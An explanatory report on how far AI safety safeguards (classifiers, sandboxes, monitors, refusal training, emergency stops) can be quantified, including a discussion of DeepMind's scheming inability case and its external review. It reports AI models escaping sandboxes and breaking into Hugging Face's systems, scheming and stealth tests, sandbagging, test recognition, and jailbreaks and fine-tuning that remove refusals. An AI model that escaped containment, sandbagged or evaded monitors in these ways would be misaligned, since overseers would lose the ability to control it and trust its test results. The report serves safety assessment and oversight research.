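A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether requests and answers are harmful. Before release, the developer can measure what share of harmful requests the classifier catches, so it has a designed detection rate, much as a valve has a designed closing time.

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests. Attackers then discover a new phrasing that soon appears in a fifth of all harmful requests, and the classifier catches only half of those. The overall rate falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The share that gets through nearly triples, from 5% to 14%, although the classifier has not changed. Retraining it on the new phrasing could restore the rate. Claiming 95% in a safety case therefore commits the developer to retraining, just as the gas plant's shutdown figure committed its operator to yearly tests.

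Staff matter most when a classifier flags cases without blocking them. The image classifier that Kumari describes gives each image a risk score, which helps human reviewers decide what to look at first. If a classifier flags 95% of harmful cases but reviewers reach only 80% of those in time, together they stop 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. A classifier that blocks automatically has no review queue, but each false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer. Staff may then want to lower its sensitivity, and no design test would reveal that change.

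Sandboxes have a different weakness. Engineers can build one once and use it thousands of times, but someone has to configure it for each use. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a scale for how firmly a sandbox enforces its limits. At level 1, the program inside can ignore the limits. At level 2, it can't, but an operator could reconfigure them. At level 3, the core of the operating system enforces the limits, and they can't be reversed once applied. The scale dates from March 2026 and is still under review, but it is useful because it grades the property used in the sorting test. Even at level 3, someone can still apply the wrong limits.

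Configuration mistakes can add far more risk than weaknesses in a sandbox's design. Suppose that one escape attempt in 10,000 succeeds against a correctly configured sandbox, and that one sandbox in 200 has a mistake that lets any attempt succeed. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 1, or about 0.0051. That is about fifty times the design figure, and the mistakes account for 98% of it. Cutting the escape rate of correctly configured sandboxes tenfold would barely change the total, while halving the number of mistakes would nearly halve it. These figures are invented, but configuration flaws do occur. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through one, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report.

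Monitoring also needs upkeep because the model changes. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report. A developer that installs a more capable model and keeps the old monitor may end up with a weaker safeguard. Safety monitoring also requires extra computing, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20% during development.

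### Why "fixed" means less for a model than for steel

An AI model can become less safe even if its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same, because people may learn to do more with them. A blast wall doesn't weaken when someone discovers a new technique, and although steel corrodes, engineers know roughly how fast.

One way is to give the model new tools. A model that could only describe a cyber-attack may be able to carry one out once it has a command line and an internet connection. Another is better elicitation, which draws out more of the model's existing capability, for example with better prompts or more time to reason. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights, but it can cost far less than the original training. It can weaken refusals or teach the model something the developer filtered out.

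Small improvements in reliability compound over a long task. A model that completes each step of a ten-step attack with probability 0.8 finishes the whole attack with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Suppose someone adds a program that detects a failed step and lets the model try once more. If the second try is independent of the first, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the whole attack with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model often fails twice for the same reason. Still, a tester who measured 11% and called the model incapable would be judging the weights by how they performed with one particular set of tools.

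An inability argument therefore holds only for a limited time, which is why the sketch by Buhl and colleagues included a margin for a year of improvement. Reporting rules also allow for such change. Blockport reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also provides for risk assessment during development and after deployment.

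When developers change a machine-learning model's data or training process, NCC Group explains, its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, sometimes in areas that seem unrelated to the change. This makes it harder than in conventional software to show that a repair has introduced no new faults. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. It also depends on the mix of inputs, because a model tends to do better on inputs that were common in its training data. If the mix shifts, performance may drop even if the model stays the same.

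Developers can also run a version of a model without refusal training. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public model. This is useful because testers learn little about whether a model can do a dangerous task if it refuses to try. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A safety case that relies on refusals has to specify which versions of the model have refusal training and who can run the others.

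Nobody can check refusals in every situation, even in the public version. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that exhaustive testing is impossible and that the company relies on proxies. An engineer can blow up a sample of a blast wall and expect the rest to behave the same way, but a refusal in one conversation is much weaker evidence about the next.

### What open weights remove

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. Those requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't screen them, watch for misuse, check who the users are or close an account. Whoever runs the model chooses its tools and any sandbox, and securing the weights no longer serves a purpose. The developer can still warn people after an incident and publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies.

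That leaves filtered training data, limited capability and refusal training, and a competent user can train the refusals away. A safety case for an open model therefore rests almost entirely on properties that further training and new tools can erode. If the margin in an inability argument runs out, the developer can't add a classifier or withdraw the model, as it could with a hosted one. The margin has to last as long as anyone might use the weights.

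Other companies can restore some controls. OpenAI's policy paper asks governments to require developers, users and inference providers (services that host and run models) to secure the systems they control. This could reduce the risk from people who rent access to an open model, but it would do little to stop someone who plans an attack and runs the model on their own machines.

Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, at least for the thief. It is a common-cause failure because a single theft disables the classifiers, the monitoring and the account closures together. Suppose each of these three safeguards independently fails against a given attacker 10% of the time, so that all three fail with probability 0.001. A 1% chance that the attacker has a stolen copy raises the total to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times as high. Improving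 the classifiers without improving weight security would therefore reduce only the smaller part of the risk.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can train a second model on a first model's outputs without permission. This doesn't require a copy of the first model's weights, and the second model may learn dangerous skills without inheriting the safeguards. So even a developer that never publishes its weights can't assume that its operational controls cover everything its model makes possible.

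### Simpler guards around a model

Since developers can't fully trust the model, they can put something simpler around it. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems such as flight control, argue for this in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), drawing on older engineering practice. When engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, they add another to compensate, such as a guard that checks the system's behaviour as it runs.

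A guard can be simple if engineers can define a region of operation in which the whole system stays safe, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a viability domain. In a nuclear reactor, a few measurements of pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity are enough to tell whether the core is inside this domain, so the guard needs no detailed model of the core. It only has to act when a measurement leaves the permitted range. Engineers can test such a guard far more thoroughly than the system it protects. They can also add more layers of protection, including guards for the guards, which is called defence in depth.

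Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks for AI safety and found these ideas in only one proposal, for "Guaranteed Safe" AI. The rest relied on weak assurance, such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The comparison is a little harsh on refusal training, which does stop many harmful answers. But the refusals and the dangerous capability are in the same weights, so one successful jailbreak or round of fine-tuning can remove the protection and leave the capability.

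NCC Group gives an example of a guard that avoids this. If an AI controls a valve, conventional software or a physical stop can prevent it from opening past a safe limit, whatever the AI calculates. Such a limit is close to a design property in the traditional sense, and an engineer could analyse it like any other part of the plant. NCC Group points out that the same limit would make a random number generator safe, so the developer still has to show that the AI is worth using. The approach also probably works only where the possible outputs are simple or physically constrained.

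For frontier AI, simple guards work better for some actions than for text. A firewall can block every internet address except those on a list, and a payment system can cap what an AI agent spends. But no comparably simple check can determine whether a paragraph about viruses would help someone make a weapon. The usual guard for text is a classifier, which is also a learned model and nearly as opaque as the model it monitors. If the developer trained both on similar data, both may miss the same disguised request, in which case the classifier adds less protection than its test results suggest.

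Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models, because the developer doesn't know where others will use them. High autonomy makes it even harder. NCC Group notes that if nobody can tell in advance whether an AI's plan is safe, a monitor can only react once the system has reached an unsafe state. That may be soon enough if a tank is slowly warming, but not if the system has sent an email containing secrets.

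### How the layers change from research to public release

OpenAI now describes an arrangement closer to the one Bloomfield and Rushby wanted. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names four layers of protection: model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. The company relies on them to different degrees as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

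Developers emphasise containment during research because they can't yet count on a model in training to behave as intended. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet and isolates them with several layers, including virtual machines and network boundaries. The company concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

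When OpenAI employees use a model internally, they can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. A tight sandbox would make much of that work impossible, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. It watches especially for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. After public release, OpenAI aims to protect against both misuse and misalignment at scale. The users are now strangers, some hostile, so classifiers and account closures matter much more than they do among staff.

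This is OpenAI's own account, but the shift makes sense and affects how a safety case can use numbers. A detection rate for the public classifier doesn't apply to a research run in which staff have turned the classifier off, and a low escape rate from a sealed training environment doesn't apply to an assistant with access to the company's code. A safety case therefore needs to give the stage and model version for each figure.

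It also means that a safety case can't always wait for release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its guidelines cover technical safeguards and operational practices under separate headings. This division is sensible for assigning work, but a technical safeguard isn't necessarily a design property, since a monitoring program may depend on people to read its alerts.

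OpenAI's emergency stop for research combines a design property with an operational control. IT之家 reports that the company's "Control Room" can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Engineers designed this function into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own, and staff can time it in a drill. But someone or something must first notice the problem and give the order, and how long that takes depends on the quality of the alerts and on who is on shift. If it takes twenty minutes, the 35 seconds make up less than 3% of the total delay, and a faster switch would hardly help.

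## How far the effect of design properties can be measured

Refusal training, limited capability and filtered training data are the AI safeguards closest to design properties. If quantitative risk analysis worked for AI as it did for oil platforms, it would work best for these safeguards. Developers can test them before release and count results such as how many harmful requests the model refused or how many practice attacks it failed to complete. Simple statistics can turn such a count into a probability, but only under several conditions that AI tests often don't meet.

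### What a run without failures supports

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that complies with one request in 1,000 would pass this test about three times in four.

If the model complies with each request with probability *p*, it refuses all *n* requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of p that makes a clean result very unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject solves

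(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and when n is large, the solution is approximately

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The same rule applies to hardware. An engineer would need 60 successes in a row, or five years of monthly tests, to support the gas plant's shutdown figure of 0.05 from tests alone.

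A developer can run 30,000 short requests automatically, but running that many longer tasks is harder. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of models, describes tests of machine-learning research in which the model worked for up to two hours at a time. DeepMind did 24 of these runs. At two hours each, 30,000 would take 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of running time, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new version. Trials with human volunteers are not feasible on that scale.

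The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 requests are really 30 requests that testers sent ten times each. If the model nearly always responds the same way to the same request, the testers have about 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10%.

The trials must also resemble real use. If 1% of the harmful requests people send are in a language missing from the test set, and the model complies with half of those requests, its real failure rate is at least 0.5%. Testers could still collect 30,000 refusals from their own set and claim a failure rate of 0.01%, which would be too low by a factor of at least fifty.

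### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when they put software into aircraft and trains. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for critical aircraft systems: fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even this leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

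They assume that failures come at a constant but unknown rate, and they start with an observer who has no opinion about what that rate is. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of getting through the next thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Less observation is enough only if the observer starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure after 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

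Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In the test data of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up and are fixed early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so high confidence requires another long period without failures after the last repair. AI developers face the same difficulty when they retrain a model to resist a newly found jailbreak.

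A developer's good track record also gives only limited confidence in its next system. If all n systems that a developer built with some method met their requirements, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones. That assumption is especially doubtful for an AI model that its developer has deliberately made more capable.

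Mechanical engineers can also build in a margin. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so a test under heavy stress supports a claim about normal use. Software generally lacks such a measure of stress, because its failures depend on particular combinations of inputs rather than on the amount of any one quantity. Language models seem to have the same problem. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the same request appears inside a story, and nobody can rank the two versions by how much stress they put on the model.

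Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure probability anyone can claim for software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They reject many readers' interpretation that the earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Cheaper computing had already made far longer tests possible. As the number of tests grew, doubts about the test set-up mattered more, including whether the program that marks the results is right. For AI models, the marker is often another AI model. If it notices only 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises modestly, from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). But if it always misses one kind of harmful answer, running more tests will not reveal the problem.

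### From a threat to a score to a claim

For dangerous capabilities, developers mostly use test scores in an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the UK government's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out such an argument in full for cyber-attacks.

The argument starts from the objective that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this down into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer should at least examine the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak to help with these probably can't help with harder ones.

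The developer can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so it chooses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark these. The developer then uses experiments or expert estimates to establish how well people of different skill levels do without the model. If the non-expert with the model, or the model working alone, scores below the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that the model gives no significant uplift in this scenario.

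Each step depends on a supporting claim: that the list of risk models is adequate, the exercises resemble real attacks, the skill levels are right, the test set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use the model, the marking is correct, and the testers drew out the model's full capability. In the template, each claim is either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could attach probabilities. If a reviewer were 90% sure of each claim and the claims were independent, the probability that all six hold would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If one were wrong, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

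Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold, "no unacceptable risk", rather than a numerical one. They thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that linking test scores to one would suggest false precision. This choice was sound, because a score below apprentice level doesn't measure how often harm would occur.

The template, too, depends on operation as well as design. It covers known kinds of attack with tests, but leaves new kinds to monitoring after release, backed by a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues note that harm might come faster than anyone could respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. An inability argument of this kind therefore includes a promise about the developer's future conduct as well as a claim about the model.

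In cyber-security, the argument soon became harder to make. *Gemini 2.5* reports that in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of DeepMind's hard cyber challenges, which were at the level of an experienced professional. DeepMind still judged the model below its critical level for cyber-attacks, but decided to test more often and introduce safeguards earlier.

### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit inability arguments for a real model and applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) criticises the argument in detail.

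As they describe it, DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round ordinary oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about one's own deployment. The second branch is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

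The evidence for the second branch comes from five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer doesn't catch it. An awareness test might ask the model for an angry email, which it can write only if it realises that it must first switch off a swear-word filter.

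According to *Gemini 2.5*, DeepMind gave the model 50 trials on each test. The model failed every trial on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. It did poorly on three of the stealth tests, but scored about 44% on one that involves sabotaging a decision and about 35% on another, which DeepMind describes as similar to human performance. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

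In these tests, a success by the model counts as a safety failure. If the model succeeds in none of 50 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 6%. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds also apply, so someone who started with no opinion about the rate should expect about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 50 trials. If the true rate were 6% and employees gave the model 1,000 such opportunities a day, it would succeed about 60 times a day.

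Pooling the eight tests gives 400 trials and seems to lower the bound to 0.75%. However, Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tests follow one pattern, in which the model must notice that it can't finish the task without changing a configuration file. They count about three distinct tests in all. Hundreds of nearly identical trials can support a tight bound on that behaviour, but they provide little evidence about awareness that a model builds up from its instructions, from stored memory or over many sessions.

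### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. For some, it was their first safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement. The team used Assurance 2.0, a demanding method for building and examining safety cases. One reviewer, Bloomfield, had helped develop it with Rushby.

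The reviewers' most important objection is to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed. The published case labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

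Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples in which software caused large losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars.

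These examples count against the broad premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents. DeepMind's case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of a billion dollars, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of it. But if an honest mistake can get past the usual checks and cause two billion dollars of damage, a deliberate error that looks like an honest mistake might get past them too. That would take some stealth, though probably less than the most skilled humans have, so the premise is at best unproven.

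The reviewers also describe routes to severe harm that require neither ability. For instance, an employee might give a coding agent far too many permissions, and a code reviewer might approve its faulty change. DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. That claim covered such routes, but DeepMind's argument addressed only scheming.

A second group of objections concerns what the case left out. It contained no system model, meaning a description of what exactly DeepMind considered safe. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory, permissions and human supervisors, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They drew their own system model with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. That conclusion is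 a little harsh, because *Gemini 2.5* reports that the tests used scaffolding, software that helps a model reason and act in several steps. Still, test scaffolding differs from the system employees use, which has its own memory and access to company code.

The case also had no risk target and no figure for the residual risk. DeepMind itself listed many possible defeaters, such as that a model may act too fast for its overseers and that the human baselines came from very few people. It did not estimate how much risk each one left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

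Perhaps the most damaging omission is that the case gives no account of the operational controls. The first branch of the argument relies on oversight, but DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or what they can stop. Readers therefore can't judge whether oversight of the model is as strong as oversight of employees. DeepMind presented this as an argument about the model's limits, but it relies heavily on an operational control.

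The seriousness of these gaps depends on the purpose of the case, which the reviewers could not establish. A research paper that demonstrates a new set of tests doesn't need a residual-risk figure, but a case that supports a model's release does. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that the case had some role in the release decision. Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually clear by industry standards and see its gaps as typical of the field.

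### How the reviewers weighed the tests

Barrett and colleagues considered using likelihood ratios to express how strongly test results support the claim that a model lacks an ability. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model lacks some ability. A model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, failing the tests raises the probability that the model lacks the ability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. If the tests are so narrow that a model with the ability would fail half the time, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%.

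Both calculations use the same test result and differ only in the reviewer's opinion of the tests. Barrett and colleagues found such opinions too subjective to publish as numbers, so they used verbal grades. They judged that the tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model can't reliably do the things DeepMind tested, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

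In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels, so a developer had no agreed level of risk to compare a score with. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, lists a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

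The scores have probably moved as well. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi notes that DeepMind reported gains on misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, without giving details, and that DeepMind considered the model too inconsistent. Inconsistency provides limited reassurance when a model gets many attempts. At a 2% success rate, a model would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

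### Weak elicitation

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't know how to bring it out. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for elicitation as thorough as the attacker in the risk model could manage. If that attacker is sophisticated, testers should improve prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Even then, some people may have better methods that they haven't shared, and a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on.

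Running more trials does not correct for a poor prompt or weak scaffolding. The 3/n rule accounts only for sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. If better scaffolding would raise a model's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, further trials with the old scaffolding will only make the tester more certain of the lower figure.

The number of attempts also affects the measured improvement. In DeepMind's cyber tests, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while the models it was compared with had 10 to 30. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt solves a challenge about 40% of the time with 10 attempts, but about 92% of the time with 50. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts.

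### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. For example, it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, reasoning that a model couldn't easily keep hiding an ability while training rewards it for using it. They acknowledged that fine-tuning can also fail, for instance if the training examples show an approach that doesn't suit the model.

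DeepMind listed test recognition and sandbagging among the doubts about its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind took no measures against them. The problem is circular for tests of situational awareness, because a model with this ability is better able to recognise the test and deliberately underperform. A low score could therefore come from a very weak model or a very strong one.

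A model's ability to recognise tests could quickly ruin a statistical bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and refuses harmful requests whenever it does. Out of 300 refusals, only about 30 come from trials in which the model behaved as it would with a real user, so the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. If the model recognises 99% of tests, only about three such trials remain and the bound is about 63%, which is nearly useless.

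To correct for this, a developer would have to know how often the model recognises a test. It can count the cases in which the model writes that it suspects one, but this gives only a minimum, because a model might suspect a test without writing so. The developer would also need to find out whether recognition changes what the model does, perhaps by comparing its behaviour on obvious tests and on requests copied from real use.

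### Adversaries who search for failures

The 3/n rule assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the tests, but an attacker looks for the requests that work. Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 attempts raise the chance to 95%. A capable attacker will do better by learning from each refusal. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can also reuse it and publish it, and the failure rate may then be close to 100% for everyone who has read it.

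An average refusal rate is therefore a reasonable measure for careless or curious users and a poor one for determined attackers. The US nuclear regulator left sabotage out of its numerical safety goals for a similar reason.

A better measure for attackers is the effort they need to find a jailbreak. Suppose several red teams spend a total of 1,000 hours on a model and find none. By the same arithmetic as before, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which people of their skill find jailbreaks is about 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker with 300 hours would have a 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, chance of finding at least one. This is a weak guarantee for 1,000 hours of work, but it bounds how likely an attacker is to succeed with a given amount of effort.

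It still depends on real attackers being no better than the red teams. The hours also have to be reasonably independent, because ten testers who all try the same popular tricks learn little more than one would. If thousands of people attack a public model and share what they find, they will soon have spent more hours on it than any red team.

### When a rough bound is useful

Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect regard attaching probabilities to failures of this kind as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation which leaves little confidence in a system is "a benefit, not a defect", because people learn from it that they are about to rely on something unproven. They recommend stating a claim with the confidence in it and letting others decide whether that is good enough.

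For an AI safeguard, the developer could start with the bound and multiply it by allowances for what the tests may have missed. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, which gives a bound of 0.1%. The developer allows a factor of two in case the model recognised half of the tests, and a factor of ten for requests more cleverly worded than those in the test set. The adjusted bound is 2%. If the rest of the safety case still works when one ordinary harmful request in 50 gets through, the developer doesn't need to know the true rate. A reviewer who thinks the factor of ten should be 50 can recalculate the bound as 10%.

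This only works if the developer states the model version, the kind of user, the test set and the period for which the bound should hold. It also works better for modest claims, because allowances for several doubts can easily multiply to a factor of 1,000. A developer who needs a failure rate below one in a million would then need three billion successful trials. The factors are also guesses, and no allowance on an average refusal rate is clearly large enough to cover a determined attacker.

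Inability tests have a similar use. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds, so that a model triggers an alarm well before it becomes dangerous and a moderate improvement in tools doesn't invalidate the conclusion. Tests are much better at disproving inability than at proving it, because a single clear success shows that a model can do something, while even 300 failures leave room for doubt.

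The table sets out which parts of an argument about design properties testers can count.

| Part of the argument | What testers can count | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| List of threats | Nothing directly | Whether anything important is missing |
| Proxy tasks | How people of known skill score | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Test result | Successes and failures, with a 95% bound | Whether the trials were independent and the marking was right |
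| Elicitation | The gain from each method they tried | What others will achieve with better methods |
| Resistance to attack | Red-team hours without a jailbreak | How skilled and persistent real attackers are |
| Threshold | Nothing directly | Which score is too high |

A developer can measure how reliably a model refuses ordinary harmful requests mostly by counting failures, and can defend an upper bound of around 1% or 0.1% on the failure rate for a particular version. The argument that a model has limited capability rests mostly on judgement, with counting only a small part. The same is true of training-data filtering, because a developer has to use capability tests to find out whether it worked.

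The judgement about where to set a threshold can decide the verdict even when the score is precise. On DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. The model stayed below the alert threshold because DeepMind had set it above human performance, reasoning that short, self-contained tasks are unusually easy for AI. This argument is reasonable, but a more cautious developer could have set the threshold at three quarters of human performance and might have issued an alert for the same runs.

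## How far the effect of operational controls can be measured

Once a model is in use, its developer can count how many sessions a monitor checked, how many hours it was down and how long staff took to act on its alerts. A risk analyst can use such counts by splitting an operational control into four parts:

- Coverage is the share of risky activity that goes through the control.
- Availability is the chance that the control is running when a problem occurs.
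- Detection is the chance that it flags a real problem while running.
- Timely response is the chance that somebody stops a flagged problem before it does harm.

As along a path in an event tree, each part is conditional on the ones before it, and the control's overall effect is their product:

share stopped = coverage × availability × detection × timely response

If a monitor covers all activity, runs 98% of the time, detects 95% of real problems while running and gets a timely response to 90% of those it detects, it stops about 84% of real problems (1 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) and fails to stop the other 16%.

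| Change to the monitor | Share of problems missed |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Detection rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 13% |
| Timely response rises from 0.90 to 0.99 | 8% |
| Both rise to 0.99 | 4% |
| Coverage falls from 1 to 0.90 | 25% |

Faster staff help more than a better detector here because response is the weakest part. But improving one part may affect another. If the developer raises detection to 0.99 by making the monitor more sensitive, false alarms will also increase. If handling them reduces timely response from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of problems missed rises to 17.5%.

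Coverage must also be measured as the share of real problems that occur in monitored sessions, not the share of all sessions that are monitored. If a monitor checks 95% of sessions but half of the real problems occur in the other 5%, its coverage is 0.5. It misses that half and some of the problems in the sessions it checks, for a total of 58%.

### Logs, planted cases and drills

Logs can show coverage and availability if the developer has a complete list of what should have been covered. Control Room, OpenAI's emergency stop for research, helps to produce such a list. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job needs an identifier from Control Room before a model will generate output for it. A job run outside the system would be missing from the list, but OpenAI keeps checking for such jobs, according to a Russian press report (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему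 Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*).

Control Room is also designed to deny all requests if it breaks down, so poor availability reduces research time but doesn't leave a model running without an emergency stop. Availability, one of the four numbers, matters much less with this design. For a monitor without it, an availability of 0.98 means about 175 hours a year without monitoring.

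Logs are useful only if they are accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed training guidelines that include tamper-proof records, so that AI agents can't easily hide what they have done, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

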